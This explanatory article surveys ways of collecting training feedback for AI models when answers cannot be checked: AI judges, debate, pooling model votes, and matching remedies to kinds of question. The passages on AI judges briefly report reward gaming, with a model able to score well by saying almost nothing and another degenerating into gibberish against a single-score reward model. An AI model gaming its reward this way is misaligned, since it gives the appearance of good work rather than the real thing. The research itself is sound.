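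Many important judgments have no such check. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trains models to recognise promising research, using citations as a sign of what the scientific community values. This makes training depend on approval again, and a paper can attract citations because its subject is fashionable or its authors are famous.

### AI judges and written principles

When a program can't check an answer, developers can write down principles and have an AI judge apply them. Written principles are easier to inspect and change than the unstated preferences of thousands of raters. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used a judge that rated answers from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning) and gave the highest reward for a 3. A model could score a 3 by saying almost nothing, so another judge rated helpfulness, and unhelpful answers earned no reward. After training,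 the model treated political subjects more consistently than all the leading models it was compared with.

Rewarding the midpoint makes sense for a dispute about values. But on a factual question where one side is right, the judge could penalise the correct answer for seeming partisan. The principles would need different rules for the two kinds of question, and the judge would have to tell them apart.

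AI judges also have biases. *Dialectical Alignment* (2024) mentions concerns that they favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing, but cites research in which many of these biases were minor or correctable. In the same research, strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Such agreement is reassuring if the goal is to match human preferences, but a judge that agrees with people will also prefer a confident error if they do.

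Developers can reduce this problem by training AI judges on questions with known correct verdicts, an approach covered in the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024). As with human raters, skill on those questions may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

The form of a judge's verdict can affect how easily a model learns to exploit it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a reward model that scored each piece of writing separately with an AI judge that compared pieces in pairs. Some answers from the model trained on single scores degenerated into gibberish. The model trained with the pairwise judge scored 1.01 points higher on a writing test, even though that judge had done worse on some standard tests of reward models. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay reliable once a model trains against it.

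### Debate between models

In a debate, one AI model criticises an answer, another defends it, and a human judge decides which has the better case. A judge who would have missed an error may recognise it once the critic points it out. Li and colleagues suggest using debate to help Community Notes raters, with the critic looking for misused sources, missing evidence and faulty logic.

Results for debate and AI critics have been mixed so far. Jain and colleagues cite research in which debate helped only when the debaters knew more than the judge, for example when only they could read the relevant document. In other research they cite, an AI critic outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. Debate can also fail if the more persuasive side is wrong, or if both models share a misconception and neither raises the right objection.

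### Pooling the answers of AI models

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pooling AI models' answers improves accuracy when the answers can't be checked. Five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert subjects and events that happened after their training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question.

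The researchers tried a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None reliably beat a single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, weighting votes by predicted popularity raised one model's accuracy from 61% to 70% but lowered another's from 74% to 67%. On questions about future events, every method did about as well as guessing.

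The models made too many of the same mistakes for their errors to cancel. When several of them got a problem wrong in a mathematics test, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Even when the researchers showed them random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models tended to make the same choice, with correlations of up to 0.35. Increasing the randomness of each model's answers hardly helped, changing its most common answer on only 2.9% of questions.

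The models rarely included the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule relies on, though they predicted each other's answers better than they identified the truth. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. That figure comes from only 35 questions, and the test's makers chose questions that leading models got wrong.

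The other sets had 100 questions each, so the study could have missed improvements of a few percentage points. It also tested models answering from memory. Agreement was more useful in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where the AI fact-checker searched the web on every run. It was right about 92% of the time on sentences where more than 62% of its runs agreed, and 60.5% of the time on the rest. The researchers had trained it for this task, so searching alone may not explain why agreement was more useful. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' predictions of consensus to flag risky questions for a search or human review.

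### Matching remedies to questions

The best way to collect feedback depends on whether and when anyone can establish the answer. Some disputed questions concern facts and others concern values. Public records can settle how many votes a candidate received even if millions of people reject the result, so experts should check such claims where possible. Bridging is better suited to finding wording that people on both sides will accept.

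For matters of taste, human approval may be what developers want to measure. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of feedback about stories. The models' scores for overall constructiveness correlated at 0.43 with separate human ratings, compared with 0.38 for a group of AI judges. Developers still need to check that raters have stable opinions, for example by repeating some questions and letting people say they have no preference.

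| Kind of question | Example | Suitable remedies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Does this program work? | Verifiable rewards; for factual claims, raters with evidence and a separate accuracy score | The check covers only part of what the user wants |
| Checkable later | Will this product meet my needs? | Ratings after the outcome; simulated outcomes; more weight for raters with good records | People never see the outcome or misjudge its cause |
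| Disputed | Did a candidate receive no votes? Is a tax fair? | Expert checks and shared evidence for facts; bridging or written principles for values | Vague answers, or errors that both sides accept |
| Matter of taste | Which poem is better? | Ordinary preferences, with repeated questions and a "no preference" option | Raters have no stable opinion, or training carries their taste over to factual answers |
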